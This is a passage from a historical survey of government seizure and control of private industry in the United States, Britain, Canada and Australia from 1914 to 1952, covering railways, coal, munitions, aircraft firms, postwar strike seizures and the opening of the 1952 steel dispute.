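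Suppose the Ohio pump factory loses $30,000 during three months under seizure. Of that, $5,000 comes from a raise that the government put into effect, and the rest from a jump in the price of brass. Under the measure that the Court let stand in *Pewee*, the owner could claim the $5,000.

This kind of compensation ended when the seizure did, so an owner who got the factory back with a new union contract would then have to pay the higher wages itself. This helps explain why Ken-Rad cared much more about the wage order than about the Army's presence.

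An owner whose plant the government took illegally could be worse off. In the 1952 steel case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that its earlier decisions left doubt about whether such an owner could recover anything in the Court of Claims. It added that some of the damage from taking over a working business might be impossible to measure.

### Enemy-owned companies

The government went further when it believed that Germans or Japanese owned a company in the United States. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, it could take the company's shares and become the owner. These were nationalizations, although the government intended to sell most of the companies eventually.

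The US government had used the same law in the First World War against the American branch of Merck, the German drug company. In 1919 a group led by the branch's former owners bought it back at auction on condition that they cut all ties with the German parent, so there are still two separate companies called Merck.

In the Second World War, the Office of Alien Property Custodian took ownership by issuing vesting orders. Officials had issued 19,555 by 1953, covering patents, copyrights and real estate as well as businesses, according to the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*. *Time* put the number of companies taken at 434. Hanna lists 17 of them, worth about $195 million together, whose products ranged from aircraft and rayon to beer and asthma remedies. The government held a majority of the shares in all but two of the 17.

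Owning the shares gave the government simpler control than it had at Woods or Ward. It could vote to replace the directors, and it did so at many of the 17 companies. Five also got new presidents. Hanna, who favors public ownership, reports that most of the companies did quite well financially.

The largest was General Aniline & Film, which made dyes, chemicals and photographic equipment. The government took it in 1942, arguing that its Swiss owners were a front for the German chemical company I.G. Farben. The Swiss contested this for two decades before reaching a compromise with the Justice Department, and the government sold its shares in the company in March 1965. The government sold General Dyestuff in 1953, but former shareholders or their successors were still suing over it in the U.S. Court of Claims case *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971).

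### How long control lasted

| Business | Who ran it | Time under government control |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Commerce Department, with Avery still managing by telephone | Under 2 weeks |
| Railroads, 1943–44 | Their own presidents, as Army colonels | 3 weeks |
| Brewster | Navy, then a new private board | 1 month |
| Air Associates | Army, then new managers | 2 months |
| Pewee coal mine | Its own president | 5 months |
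| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | Army | Nearly 10 months |
| S. A. Woods | Army, then the Murray Company | 3 years |
| 17 enemy-owned companies | Directors answerable to the government | Median of 7 years |
| General Aniline & Film | Directors answerable to the government | About 23 years |

Token seizures were usually short because the government could leave once the workers had returned and the immediate dispute had eased. If the owner was still defiant, though, leaving meant returning the business to the person who had caused the seizure. The government faced this problem at Woods and Ward until the war ended.

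The government was not willing to return the enemy-owned companies to their owners, and the 60-day rule for struck plants did not apply to these companies. It had to find a buyer, and sometimes also settle with people who claimed they had owned the shares all along. It had sold eight of Hanna's 17 companies by the end of 1948 but still held four in 1956.

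## State control of industry in Britain and other democracies, 1914–1951

Britain took control of its railways on August 4, 1914, the day it entered the First World War and more than three years before Wilson seized the American ones. By 1918 the British government also controlled the coal mines and had set up more than 200 munitions factories of its own. It had returned control of nearly all the private businesses to their shareholders by the end of 1921. The government controlled most of the same industries again in the Second World War, but this time it nationalized coal and the railways soon afterward.

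### The railways, 1914–1921

British ministers could take the railways under an existing law. An act of 1871 let the secretary of state for war take possession of any railway in an emergency, under a one-week warrant that he could renew. The owners had a right to full compensation, and an arbitrator would set the amount if the two sides could not agree.

The government also had an organization ready, the Railway Executive Committee, which it had set up in 1912 after a confrontation with Germany over Morocco. The committee was made up of the general managers of leading companies. When the war began, it ran the railways as one system, under Herbert Walker of the London & South Western. Its members kept their company jobs, whereas McAdoo later made his railroad managers give theirs up. Unlike the Railroads' War Board in Washington, which was also a committee of executives, it had legal authority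 over the lines, and no company lost money by giving up traffic.

The government guaranteed the railway companies their net income of 1913, so they did not lose money. In return, they carried troops and military supplies without charge, which makes the cost of control hard to judge. Suppose a railway earned £5 million in 1913 but only £3.5 million from its paying customers in 1917. The government owed it £1.5 million. If it had also carried military traffic that would normally have cost £2 million, taxpayers were £500,000 better off, even though the accounts showed a subsidy.

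The railways' finances got worse after the armistice. The government granted railway workers an eight-hour day in early 1919, then tried to cut their wages that September. The workers struck for nine days, and the government agreed to maintain their pay for another year. It did not raise freight rates until January 1920, so it held down the price of shipping goods at public expense, as the American government did in 1919.

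The Railways Act of August 1921, passed a few days after government control ended, required about 120 railway companies to merge into four large regional ones from January 1923. Shareholders therefore ended up with stakes in the merged companies instead of their original railways. The Act also provided £60 million to settle all claims arising from government control. A tribunal had to set rates that would allow the new companies to earn roughly what their predecessors had earned in 1913, but they never earned that much. Mergers were also planned under the American law of 1920, but they were voluntary and never took place.

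### Munitions

In the spring of 1915 the British army was short of shells, and the government created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George. The Munitions of War Act, passed that July, let him declare any private factory doing munitions work a "controlled establishment". The owners still kept and managed the factory, but the Act limited their profits and required them to get the ministry's approval to change wages.

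The profit limit was part of a bargain with the unions. Parliament banned strikes in munitions work and suspended union rules that restricted output, such as those reserving certain jobs for skilled men. Workers who left a munitions factory without a certificate from their employer could not take another job for six weeks. Unions would not have accepted these terms if the extra output had just enriched the owners, so a company could keep only its average profit from the last two years before the war plus one-fifth. If it had averaged £10,000 and now made £20,000, it kept £12,000 and the government took £8,000. In 1917 a general tax on excess profits replaced this levy.

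By the end of the war, the ministry supervised about 20,000 controlled establishments. It was their main customer and controlled their profits and labor, so it did not need to occupy them.

The ban on strikes worked less well. About 200,000 miners in South Wales stopped work in July 1915, although the government had just applied the act to their dispute. The government could not prosecute or replace that many people, so within a week Lloyd George had conceded most of their demands.

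The ministry also built and equipped its own national factories. Local committees of businessmen ran many of those making shells, and arms companies ran others for a fee. The ministry itself ran the largest explosives works, at Gretna on the Scottish border. After the war the government closed or sold most of these factories. It tried making locomotives at its old arsenal in Woolwich. According to *Government and Industry*, a chapter of the official British history of war production, the locomotives were somewhat better finished than commercial ones but cost far more.

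The official history warns against concluding too much from the locomotives, because Woolwich was designed for experimental work and employed unusually skilled people. In the Second World War, 43 state ordnance factories employed more than 300,000 people. According to the history, most of the factories were at least as efficient as private companies making similar weapons. They had newer buildings and equipment than most private companies, which probably helped more than public ownership did.

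Britain also revived the practice of hiring companies to run government-owned factories, and had 265 such factories in March 1945. The Air Ministry complained in 1940 that managers on a fixed fee had no fear of losing money. But the committee that considered the complaint found no such factory with higher costs than the average commercial firm.

### The coal mines and the Sankey Commission

Government control of coal began in July 1915, when Parliament limited its price to four shillings a ton above the prewar level. After more labor trouble in South Wales, the government took control of the mines there in December 1916, and of the rest of the country's mines the following March. It appointed a railway manager, Guy Calthrop, as coal controller. The owners and their managers still ran the pits, while Calthrop decided where the coal went and negotiated national wage increases.

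Mines that exported coal made large profits, and many that supplied the home market did not. The government promised each owner a profit based on prewar earnings. Under a 1918 agreement, an owner who earned £100 above that level paid £80 in excess profits tax and £15 to the controller, and kept £5. The controller used his share to support the mines that earned less than their promised profit. This let him pay similar wage increases in good and bad coalfields, but it left owners with little reason to cut costs.

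In early 1919 the miners voted by about six to one to strike for higher pay, a six-hour day and nationalization. Lloyd George, by then prime minister, persuaded them to wait for a commission under a judge, John Sankey. Its other members were three mine owners, three other businessmen, three miners' leaders, and three economists and writers sympathetic to the miners.

In March, Sankey recommended a raise of two shillings a day and a seven-hour day, and said that the existing system of ownership could not continue. The government accepted the raise and the shorter day. In June the commission split over ownership. Sankey and the six members on the miners' side wanted the government to buy the mines, though they disagreed on details. Five of the six businessmen opposed this. The sixth, Arthur Duckham, proposed merging the mines of each district into one private company with workers on its board.

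Sankey argued that about 1,500 separate owners could not make the best use of a limited national resource, and that relations between owners and miners had broken down. The commission's members did agree that the government should buy the rights to unmined coal from the landowners, who collected a royalty on every ton.

That August, Lloyd George rejected nationalization and offered a plan closer to Duckham's, which the miners refused. He depended on a largely Conservative majority in Parliament, and the commission's split gave him grounds to reject Sankey's advice. The miners felt betrayed because they had given up a strike when their position was strongest.

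Government control of the coal mines lasted as long as high export prices covered its cost. In the winter of 1920–21 these prices collapsed, and control began to cost the Treasury millions of pounds a month. In February 1921 the government announced that it would return the mines to their owners on March 31, instead of at the end of August as it had planned.

The owners could not pay the existing wages without the government's pooling of profits. They offered separate rates in each district, which meant cuts of 40 percent or more in some places. The miners wanted to keep national wages and a national pool. When they refused the new terms, the owners locked out about a million of them. The railway and transport unions had promised to strike in support but called off the strike on April 15, which miners remembered as Black Friday. The miners returned to work in early July on terms close to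 those the owners had offered, with a temporary government subsidy to soften the cuts.

The American government guaranteed its railroads' income for six months after returning them in 1920, while the British coal industry got only about six weeks' notice that state control would end. A longer transition would not have restored export prices, but it might have spread out the wage cuts. The British government paid another subsidy in 1925 to avoid a strike. When it ran out in 1926, a new lockout led to a general strike.

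### The Emergency Powers Acts

In August 1939, just before the Second World War, the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* (1939) gave the government power to make defense regulations. It let ministers take possession or control of "any property or undertaking" and acquire any property except land. On May 22, 1940, with German troops advancing through France, Parliament extended the act to cover people as well as property. An Australian minister who introduced a similar bill that June told senators that both houses had passed the British extension in under three hours (Hansard, 1940).

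Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and a member of Winston Churchill's coalition government, presented the 1940 bill to the House of Commons. He said that industry across a wide field would now work for the community rather than for private profit, and that the tax on excess profits would rise to 100 percent. James Maxton, a left-wing member, complained in the same debate (Hansard, 1940) that Attlee was precise about how the government would direct workers but vague about what it would do with property.

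The regulations let ministers requisition a company's buildings and machines, or appoint an authorized controller to take charge of the business while the shareholders kept ownership. Under Regulation 78, a minister with the Treasury's consent could also transfer all of a company's shares to people he named, at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This allowed ministers to nationalize companies by order, without a new act of Parliament for each one.

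Ministers rarely used Regulation 78. A Treasury list in Hansard (1952) includes Short Brothers, the instrument maker S. G. Brown and a colliery near Nottingham whose shareholders received sixpence for each £1 share. By the end of 1946 the colliery owed the government almost £180,000.

### Short Brothers, 1943

Short Brothers had built aircraft since 1909. It designed the Sunderland, a flying boat that hunted submarines, and the four-engine Stirling bomber. The air minister was satisfied with its designs, but its factories were slow. Lord Geddes told the House of Lords that the company had at one time needed about 120,000 hours of labor to build an aircraft, while another firm needed 40,000 for a comparable one. He said the people at Short Brothers were artists who could not adapt to mass production.

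The government tried several milder remedies before taking over the company, as the Lords debate in Hansard's *Short Brothers* shows. Two investigators, Sir George Schuster and Robert Barlow, reported that the company's main weakness was its senior management. The Ministry of Aircraft Production suggested a new chairman, but the directors rejected its candidate and chose Sir Frederick Heaton, then overruled his proposals. Sir Stafford Cripps, who had become minister in November 1942, appointed a controller, who soon reported that he could not succeed without complete control of the company. In March 1943 Cripps took all the shares.

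Lord Teviot, who opened the debate, accepted that the ministry had to manage Short Brothers but not that it had to own it. The government had taken over the railways again in 1939 and was paying their shareholders a fixed sum each year, and he asked why it could not do the same for Short Brothers. Lord Sherwood replied for the government that it had taken over the whole railway industry, while Short Brothers was only one weak part of the aircraft industry. This was a poor answer, since the government could just as easily have paid rent for a single company.

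Other speakers gave better arguments. Shareholders appoint directors, so a controller could not replace a hostile board while the shareholders kept that right. Lord Brabazon, a former minister of aircraft production, said that if the ministry changed what the company made, the shareholders might sue for damage to its reputation and future business. Geddes thought it unfair to reorganize the company so drastically at the shareholders' expense. Cripps told the Commons that he could requisition physical assets but not a business (Hansard, 1943).

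The US Army had faced the same obstacle at S. A. Woods, whose defiant managers owned a controlling interest. Regulation 78 let Cripps buy out the shareholders, who elected the board.

The government paid 29 shillings and 3 pence for each ordinary share, the middle of the stock market quotations on March 17. With the preference shares, the total came to £1,472,182. The shareholders argued that a buyer of the whole company should pay what the whole business was worth, which could be more than the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a business was worth £2 million and its million shares traded at £1.50, they wanted £2 million rather than £1.5 million. They lost in the Court of Appeal, which held in *Short v Treasury Commissioners* that shareholders are not "part owners of the undertaking" and owned only their shares, for which the government had paid the market price.

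In the first year under the new management, Short Brothers delivered 69 percent more aircraft than in the year before, with fewer workers on average. Cripps gave the figures in reply to a question from Schuster, who had investigated the company (Hansard (1944)). The figures are encouraging but do not prove that ownership made the difference. A week later, another member reminded Cripps of his earlier statement that no valid comparison would be possible, because some production changes had been planned before the takeover (Hansard (1944)). Factories also usually need less labor per aircraft as they gain experience. At Brewster in the United States, output rose sharply under a new private manager.

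After Cripps's success, an MP asked whether he would take over the rest of the aircraft industry, and he said no. At General Aircraft, another troubled manufacturer, he had appointed a controller without taking over its shares.

Business owners worried more about what would happen after the war. Cripps told the Commons that the regulation made no provision for giving shares back and that a later government would decide. Churchill said nationalizing the aircraft industry was a question for voters. In 1952 the government still held the shares in the old company, which by then owned 82 percent of an aircraft maker in Belfast.

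### Power Jets, 1944

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, founded Power Jets in 1936 with two former pilots and a group of investment bankers to develop his design for a jet engine. The bankers put up £2,000 at first and soon ran short of money. The engine ran for the first time in April 1937, but the Air Ministry did not sign a £5,000 contract until the following March. In 1939 the ministry began paying all the company's expenses. A plane with one of Whittle's engines flew in May 1941.

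By then the ministry had decided that Power Jets should do only research and that the car maker Rover should produce the engines. Rover and Whittle quarreled, and Rolls-Royce took over Rover's work at the end of 1942. By the end of 1943, the government had spent about £1.3 million on Power Jets, more than sixty times what private investors had put in (Nahum 2002, *World War to Cold War*).

In April 1943 Whittle himself proposed nationalizing all the companies working on jet engines. He argued that only Power Jets' shareholders had risked their own money, while the other firms had worked under government contracts and received much of Power Jets' knowledge. Cripps decided to nationalize only Power Jets. He wanted a national research center for jet engines and lacked the workers and materials to build a new one.

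The directors had little bargaining power because the government already owned their factory and machinery. Cripps told them that if they did not agree on a price, he would take back the factory and move the employees to a new government company. Power Jets would be left with only its patents, which the government could use for its own purposes anyway. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, the Treasury would not offer more than £100,000 at first, and the ministry refused arbitration. The directors reluctantly accepted about £135,500 in January 1944.

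Whittle's two original partners received about £46,800 each, and the outside investors got just over three times their investment. Whittle, who had given his shares to the government, received an interim award of £10,000 that spring, which a royal commission later raised to £100,000. One shareholder's lawyers complained that the directors had sold just as the invention had become enormously valuable. The government had announced the jet engine to the public on January 6, crediting Whittle, while it was buying his company.

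Cripps denied that he was starting a general policy. He told the Commons that the government had supplied the premises and machinery and now wanted them back on fair terms (Hansard (1944)). This was reasonable for the factory, but the patents were harder to value, and refusing arbitration meant that nobody independent judged whether the price was fair. Short Brothers' shareholders, whose shares Cripps had taken by order, at least had a right to arbitration.

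The government meant to expand Power Jets. It merged the company with its own jet engine researchers from Farnborough and put some eminent engineers on the board. Employment rose from 1,086 to 1,327 in the first year. Whittle became chief technical adviser and wanted the company to develop complete engines, make a small batch of each and pass the finished designs to manufacturers. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland refused because they had their own designs by then and did not want to take instructions from a government-owned competitor.

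The government sided with the manufacturers and restricted the company to research. Whittle resigned in January 1946, as did sixteen of his leading engineers. Chronicle (Levin)'s *Jet Engine Experts Resign* (1946), published in New Zealand, reported that one of them told a newspaper they had promising designs that would now probably never be built. Others did not want to become civil servants. According to Chronicle (Levin)'s *Jet Experts Want to See Their Engines Made* (1946), only two of the sixteen were going to stay in the aircraft industry, and most of the rest planned to work on gas turbines for use on land. In July 1946 the company became the National Gas Turbine Establishment.

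John Wilmot, the minister of supply, defended the change in Parliament, saying that the government contributed most by doing research and leaving manufacture to companies that could expand quickly in an emergency (Hansard, 1946). A Conservative member replied that the engineers had left because they did not want nontechnical officials to boss them about.

The government therefore got the building, the equipment and the patents, but within two years it had lost many of the people who had made the company worth buying. This did Britain's jet industry less harm than might be expected, because the companies working on jets had been sharing technical information through a joint committee since 1941, and much of what Whittle's team knew had already reached other firms. In October 1944, only six months after starting the project, Rolls-Royce ran the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the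 world. Nahum concludes that officials had supported Whittle for too long and should have brought in the established engine makers sooner. The Nene is good evidence for this view, though Whittle's admirers blamed the government for giving him too little support.

### Canada and Australia

Canada nationalized Eldorado, a company that mined radium and uranium at Great Bear Lake in the far north and refined the ore at Port Hope, Ontario. The mine closed in 1940 but reopened in 1942, when the American and British atomic bomb projects needed uranium. C. D. Howe, Canada's minister of munitions, wanted the government to control the supply, but it could not discuss uranium in public. An open offer for the company would have drawn attention to uranium and probably raised the share price, so Howe had Eldorado's president, Gilbert LaBine, quietly buy shares on the government's behalf.

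The government could not acquire every share through secret buying, and in January 1944 it announced that it was expropriating the rest. LaBine stayed on as president. The shareholders who sold in 1942 and 1943 did not know who the buyer was or why uranium had become important, so they could not judge what their shares were worth. Short Brothers' shareholders, by contrast, knew that the government was taking their shares and could go to court. Eldorado remained a government company until 1988, when it became part of Cameco, which the government later privatized.

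Wartime control did not always lead to public ownership, even when the government wanted it to. Australia's government gained close control over the private banks during the war, and in 1945 Ben Chifley's Labor government made much of that control permanent. Two years later, after losing a court case over part of the 1945 law, Chifley tried to nationalize the banks. The High Court struck down the main provisions in 1948, an appeal to London failed in 1949, and Chifley lost the election that December. The constitution gave the government broad power over industry in wartime, but not enough to nationalize the banks in peacetime.

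### Why some industries stayed public

In 1945 many British business owners feared that the government would keep whatever it had controlled during the war. Howlett (1995), in *‘The Thin Edge of the Wedge?’*, says these fears focused on the few companies the government had nationalized, and above all on Short Brothers. But wartime control was a poor predictor of which industries would later be nationalized.

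| Industry | During the war | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Government direction from 1942; owners kept the mines | Nationalized, January 1947 |
| Railways | Government control; fixed yearly payment to the companies | Nationalized, January 1948 |
| Steel | Government controlled supplies and prices; companies ran the mills | Nationalized, February 1951; most companies sold back after 1953 |
| Merchant shipping | Government requisitioned nearly all ships | Returned to owners, 1946 |
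| Aircraft | Government paid for most new factories and was almost the only customer | Mostly private; government kept Short Brothers |

The government had requisitioned ships more completely than it had controlled steel, yet it returned the ships and nationalized the steel companies. Much of the reason was political. Labour won a large majority in July 1945 with a program to nationalize coal, gas, electricity, inland transport and steel. Sankey had recommended nationalizing coal in 1919, but Lloyd George depended on Conservatives who opposed it.

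The condition of the industries also mattered. Coal had been in trouble for a generation, and wartime control had not fixed it. From 1942 mine managers took direction on production from government officials but still worked for the owners. Coal output fell by about a fifth during the war. In 1945 a committee of mining engineers, most of them from private companies, reported that the mines needed large investments and had to be reorganised into far fewer, bigger units. The owners had little prospect of paying for this, and the miners remembered what had happened in 1921. The government had already bought the coal in the ground, under a law that a Conservative-led government passed in 1938.

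The railways had worn out their track and trains during the war. From 1941 the government paid the companies about £43 million a year and kept anything they earned above that. At the peak of wartime traffic, they earned more than twice that amount. The government thus made money on the railways, unlike the American government, which lost money on its railroads in 1918 and 1919. But the companies ended the war without the profits they could have used for repairs.

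The aircraft companies had no similar history of failure that would persuade people they needed new owners. Even Labour ministers mostly wanted to keep the companies' design teams together. Nahum shows that the government kept much of its control without buying the companies, because few new aircraft or engines could go ahead unless the Ministry of Supply took the financial risk. This arrangement lasted about two decades. Nahum thinks it discouraged companies from acting independently, so private ownership did not bring back the prewar market either.

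Labour paid the owners of nationalized industries mostly in government stock. It valued railway shares at their stock market prices, much as Cripps had done at Short Brothers. Owners objected that these prices undervalued their companies. In 1949 the House of Lords tried to let the owners of firms being nationalized claim the value of the whole business if that was higher, but the government asked the Commons to reject the change (Hansard (1949)).

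Public ownership lasted longest where both main parties came to accept it. The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951 and began selling the steel companies back to private investors two years later, but they kept coal and the railways publicly owned.

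## Seizures after the war, 1945–1951

The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize plants until he proclaimed the end of hostilities, which President Truman did on December 31, 1946, more than a year after Japan surrendered. In the meantime he seized oil refineries, meatpacking plants, the railroads and most of the soft-coal mines, largely to end strikes over peacetime pay. The government signed a union contract that the mine owners had refused, and the owners were still paying its costs long after the government returned the mines.

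### Oil and meat

Many workers' pay fell when the war ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages Caused by Labor-Management Disputes in 1945* (1946) explains that most had been working 48 hours a week, with overtime pay for the last eight. At $1 an hour, a worker earned $52 a week on that schedule, but only $40 once the employer went back to a 40-hour week. The unions' wartime promise not to strike had also ended, and about three-quarters of the working time lost to strikes in 1945 was lost after mid-August.

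The oil workers wanted 52 hours' pay for 40 hours' work, a 30 percent raise. By October 4, 1945, strikes had closed about 50 refineries, which had a third of the country's refining capacity, and Truman ordered the Navy to take over the plants of 26 companies. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1945), he said the armed forces needed the fuel, partly to bring troops home. The union called off the strike immediately, according to a labor history podcast on Podbean.

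The 1943 act was a war measure, so Truman had to connect each seizure to the war. In *Executive Order 9685*, Truman (1946) told the Agriculture Department to take over meatpacking plants because strikes there would delay "the war effort". He had used the same phrase about oil in October 1945, which was reasonable because troopships needed fuel, but it was much less convincing when applied to the meat supply the following January.

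### The threat to draft railroad workers

On May 17, 1946, Truman seized 337 railroads to head off a strike. Eighteen of the twenty railroad unions had accepted the terms offered, but the engineers and the trainmen had not. They postponed their strike for five days, then walked out on May 23 while the government controlled the railroads. Fewer than 300 of the usual 24,000 freight trains ran, according to the National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions*. Unlike the brief railroad seizure of 1943, this one had not come with a raise that satisfied the unions.

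Truman went on the radio the next evening and compared the crisis to Pearl Harbor. He said the Army would run the trains unless enough strikers returned by four o'clock the following afternoon. At that hour he asked Congress for power to draft "all workers who are on strike against their Government". In the same speech he asked for court orders against union leaders and the loss of seniority for workers who stayed out (Truman Library, 1946). Under his proposal, any net profit from a seized industry would go to the Treasury so that owners could not gain from a seizure.

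During Truman's speech to Congress on the 1946 rail strike, an official handed him a note saying that the unions had settled on his terms. The House passed the bill to draft strikers anyway, but the Senate defeated it.

The threat seems to have mattered more than any concession. On May 22 the two unions had turned down a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Three days later they settled for 16 cents, backdated to January, plus 2.5 cents from May 22, and for a year gave up their demands for new work rules. The Army never had to try running a national railroad system with drafted engineers. The companies paid for the settlement, and the Southern Railway put the cost of its wage increases at $19.4 million.

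### The Krug-Lewis agreement

Soft-coal miners had been on strike since April 1. Their union president, John L. Lewis, wanted higher pay, a health and welfare program, and enforceable safety rules, but the mine owners would not agree. Truman seized the mines on May 21. Interior Secretary Julius Krug then negotiated directly with Lewis, and they signed a contract at the White House on May 29.

*The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck, 1947) reprints the agreement. Miners received another $1.85 a day. Each mine had to pay five cents into a new welfare and retirement fund for every ton of coal it produced. The fund would support sick, disabled and retired miners, and the families of those who had died. Krug and Lewis would each appoint one trustee, and those two would choose a third. The union alone would choose the trustees of a separate medical fund, paid for by deductions from miners'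 wages.

The safety terms were also new. The Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, had been able to inspect mines but not to make owners fix the problems it found. Under the agreement, the bureau wrote a safety code, and Krug could discipline or replace a manager who did not correct violations. If a miners' committee believed an area was immediately dangerous, the manager had to remove the workers from it.

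The owners protested the next day that the agreement was unfair and ruinous. They would have to pay into the fund but had no say in choosing a trustee. Krug had conceded a benefit that would cost the government almost nothing, since the money came from the mines' revenue.

### The second walkout

In October Lewis demanded new talks on wages and hours. He relied on a clause in the owners' 1945 contract that let either side call a conference and, 15 days after it began, give five days' notice to end the contract. The Krug-Lewis agreement had kept the 1945 terms it did not change. Krug replied that his agreement with Lewis covered the whole period of government control and that Lewis could not end it alone.

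A week before the November congressional elections, Attorney General Tom Clark decided that the miners were entitled to ask for new talks. Ten days after the elections, he issued a formal opinion that they could not end the agreement. The two positions are compatible, but Wieck records that the dispute embarrassed the administration politically.

Krug wanted Lewis to bargain with the owners instead, and offered to return the mines in January with or without an agreement. Lewis answered that the owners were not parties to the contract. On November 15 he gave notice that the contract would end at midnight on November 20.

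The government went to court, and on November 18 Judge T. Alan Goldsborough, without first hearing the union's side, ordered Lewis to stop encouraging a strike. Lewis left his notice in place, and by the deadline miners had stopped work at most of the country's soft-coal mines. The government cut passenger service on coal-burning trains by a quarter, and some cities dimmed their lights.

On December 3 Goldsborough found Lewis and the union guilty of contempt of court. The next day he fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million, or $250,000 for each of 14 days. On December 7 Lewis sent the miners back to work under the existing agreement.

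The union's main defense was the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which barred federal judges from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes. On March 6, 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the act did not apply when the government was the workers' employer. Seven justices upheld the contempt convictions. The Court cut the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that the union withdraw its notice, which it did.

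Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, thought the dispute was still between miners and owners despite "the temporary gloss of government possession". This was a fair description of how the mines ran, since the old managers were still in charge. But under the majority's view, the government could seize the mines and get an injunction that the owners could not have obtained themselves, an option it had lacked in the 1943 coal strikes.

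### Centralia

On March 25, 1947, a dust explosion killed 111 miners at Centralia, Illinois, in a mine under federal control. Inspectors had already reported dangerous conditions there. Lewis accused Krug of criminal negligence and called a six-day stoppage in memory of the dead.

According to figures Lewis drew from the Bureau of Mines, 1,723 inspections since the safety code took effect had turned up 46,521 violations. Only two mines had fully complied. On April 3 Krug closed 518 mines, which employed 102,000 workers, until they could be certified as safe. An owners' spokesman in Illinois blamed the six-day working week, saying it left too little time for maintenance.

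Krug had the power to replace managers who broke the safety code, but he still depended on them to produce the coal. The government had become responsible for safety when it seized the mines, but it had no staff of its own to run them.

### What the owners inherited

The government's power to hold the mines ended on June 30, 1947, and the Krug-Lewis agreement applied only while it held them. The owners were then free to refuse the welfare fund, but the union would not work without a contract. Their new contract kept both the fund and the safety code, according to a student project for National History Day. Payments into the fund soon rose well above what Krug had conceded.

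| Date | Payment per ton | Yearly cost to a mine producing 200,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946, under Krug | 5 cents | $10,000 |
| 1948 | 10 cents | $20,000 |
| Before March 1950 | 20 cents | $40,000 |
| From March 1950 | 30 cents | $60,000 |

The 1948 rate comes from *Van Horn v. Lewis* (1948), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and the later rates come from a news report in the Papers Past archive. The owners agreed to these increases, so Krug was not responsible for the whole cost. But he had settled the hardest question, whether the mines should pay for a fund at all. After a year of payments, the owners would have had to take away a benefit the miners already had in order to end the fund.

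Successors to the fund still provide pensions and medical care to just under 100,000 people, according to *Pensions & Retiree Health Care*, by the miners' union, UMWA. The 1946 agreement later came up in the debate over whether taxpayers should rescue the miners' pensions. The Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago* argues that they should not, because the agreement made trustees, not the government, responsible for the funds.

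### Why Congress left seizure out of Taft-Hartley

In June 1947, a week before the last of the 1943 seizure powers expired, Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act over Truman's veto. The act gave the president a way to delay a strike that threatened the nation's health or safety without having to take over the business.

The president first appoints a board to report on the dispute. The attorney general can then ask a judge to stop the strike. If the two sides have not settled after 60 days, the board reports again, and the workers vote by secret ballot on the employer's final offer within the next 15 days. Officials have five more days to certify the result, for a total of 80 days. If the workers reject the offer, the judge must lift the order and they can strike. The president then reports to Congress, which can pass a special law.

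Congress had considered including a seizure power, but the House rejected the amendment by more than three to one, as Justice Felix Frankfurter recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel case. He wrote that both industry and labor were "fiercely hostile" to seizure, and that Congress preferred to decide each case as it arose. Justice Hugo Black wrote that members apparently feared seizure would interfere with collective bargaining.

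The coal dispute supports that fear. While the government kept the mines open in late 1946, many Southern mine owners put off negotiating because they hoped for a favorable court ruling and a new labor law. Lewis already had a better contract from Krug than the owners had offered. Mary van Kleeck, who sympathized with the miners, wrote in her introduction to Wieck's study that the possibility of seizure had made both sides feel less responsible for reaching an agreement.

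The contempt case had also shown that an injunction could end a coal strike. Taft-Hartley let the government get an injunction against a strike at a private company without first becoming the employer. But in February 1950 soft-coal miners defied a back-to-work order issued under the new law and stayed out for about three more weeks, until the owners signed the contract that raised the fund payment to 30 cents.

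### The Army's 21 months with the railroads

Taft-Hartley's emergency procedure did not cover the railroads, which had their own labor law. Congress had also never repealed the 1916 law that let the president seize transportation systems in wartime, and the United States was still formally at war with Germany and Japan. Truman therefore seized the railroads again in 1948 and 1950.

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, two railroad unions called a national strike over pay and work rules. Truman ordered the Army to take over the railroads and froze the terms of employment until the unions and the owners settled (Truman Library, 1950). This time the government avoided making its own contract with the unions, and Truman's order left them to bargain with the owners (*Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, Truman Library).

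*When an Army at war must help at home* (Kirkpatrick, 2007) reports that the Army assigned only 46 officers, a sergeant and eight civilian clerks to full-time railroad duty. They were nominally responsible for the railroads of 194 companies, but the companies' managers continued to run the railroads. The worst labor trouble came in December, when workers at several major junctions called in sick at the same time. Court action and a radio appeal from Truman helped end the disruption within days.

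The seizure lasted 21 months, far longer than the three-week Army seizure of 1943–44. Because the unions had called off their strike, they had little leverage, and the companies had no urgent reason to offer more. The trainmen settled in 1951, but three other unions held out until May 1952. TIME's *LABOR* called the outcome a "bitter object lesson" for union members who liked the idea of government seizure.

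The railroad seizure attracted little notice because the trains kept running, the government imposed no new terms on the owners, and Truman had a law to rely on. He had no such law when he seized the steel mills in April 1952. The steel companies expected him to raise wages without letting them raise prices enough to cover the increase, and they sued at once. The Supreme Court was still deciding whether he could keep the mills when he ordered the return of the railroads on May 23.

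## The steel seizure of 1952

The steel dispute ran from November 1951 to July 1952 and was mostly about money. The United Steelworkers wanted a raise, and the companies refused to give one unless they could charge more for steel. The government controlled both wages and prices because of the Korean War. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8 to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days. The final settlement was close to one the two sides had almost reached at the White House in early May.

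### Separate controls on wages and prices

Prices rose quickly after the Korean War began in June 1950. In January 1951 the government imposed wage and price controls under the Defense Production Act. The Wage Stabilization Board decided how much employers could raise pay, and the Office of Price Stabilization decided how much they could charge. Officials deliberately kept the two decisions separate, because an employer who could pass every raise on to customers would have little reason to resist one, and wages and prices would push each other up.

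Congress loosened the price controls that July. Under the Capehart Amendment, companies could raise prices to cover cost increases between the start of the war and July 26, 1951. For steel this came to $2.84 a ton. The amendment did not cover any raise the steelworkers might win in 1952.

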